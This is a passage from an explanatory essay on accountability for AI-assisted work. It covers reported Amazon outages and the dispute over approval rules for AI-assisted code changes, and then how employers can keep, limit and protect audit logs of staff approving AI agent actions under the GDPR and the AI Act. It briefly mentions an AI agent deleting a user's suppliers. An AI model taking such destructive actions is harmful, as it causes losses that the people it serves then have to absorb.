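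A second dispute followed in March, after outages on Amazon's shopping site. The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false. It said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer had followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

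A follow-up article in Fortune (2026) relayed the Financial Times's finding that an internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in the incidents, and that someone had deleted the reference before the meeting. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, described a 90-day program of "controlled friction" for changes to about 335 critical systems. The program could be consistent with Amazon's denial if the extra checks depended on which system an engineer was changing rather than whether AI had helped.

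If Amazon did consider the reported rule, it would have been a mixed choice. A senior engineer has the authority to refuse a change and often the knowledge to judge it. The problem is time, because AI has let engineers produce more code than the usual review process handles well, according to the same NDTV report. Engineers also can't avoid a rule based on the system by failing to mention that they used AI.

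In the wiki incident, too, some of the people involved are unnamed. The engineer acted on the advice, but whoever was supposed to keep the wiki current and whoever connected the AI tool to it also contributed. Amazon said its systems had allowed the mistake to have a broader impact than it should have, which puts at least part of the responsibility beyond the engineer.

### Logs that record employees' decisions

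A trail detailed enough to protect Sam can also be used to monitor Sam. It contains every refusal, the time spent on each request and, if the company plants tests, Sam's score. It also contains Dana's exact words to the agent, and people type things to agents that they wouldn't put in a memo to their manager.

In Europe, these records are personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation. An employer must collect them for a specific purpose, tell employees what that purpose is, and keep only the data it needs for as long as it needs them. Sam's consent usually isn't enough, because employees can't freely refuse their employer. In Germany, a works council has a say before an employer introduces technology that can monitor staff. Article 26 of the AI Act will also require employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

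Retention is harder to settle because the two purposes conflict. France's data protection authority recommended in 2021 that organizations generally keep logs of who accessed what for six months to a year. The agent deleted Sam's suppliers in October, and the first missed payments would come in March, when a six-month log would still cover the deletion. An auditor who asked about the deletion a year later would find no record of it.

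Different parts of the log should therefore have different retention periods. A company could keep the approval record for a consequential action for as long as someone might reasonably dispute the action, which could be years for a payment. It could delete routine tool calls and most of Dana's conversation within months, keeping only the instruction that led to the action. If a dispute begins, the company should pause deletion of the records involved.

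Deleting old entries would break a hash chain built from the records themselves. The company can avoid this by storing the records separately and chaining only a hash of each record combined with a random number. When it deletes a record, it also deletes that record's random number. The chain still verifies, and nobody can recover the deleted contents by guessing likely ones and comparing hashes.

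The company also has to decide who can search the trail. Sam's manager could see the team's average response time and catch rate, while only an investigator looking into a specific incident could see that Sam took nine seconds. The log could identify approvers by code, and someone outside their department could hold the list of names. Sam should be able to see the same record, including the 61 requests before this one, because it may be the best evidence in Sam's defense.
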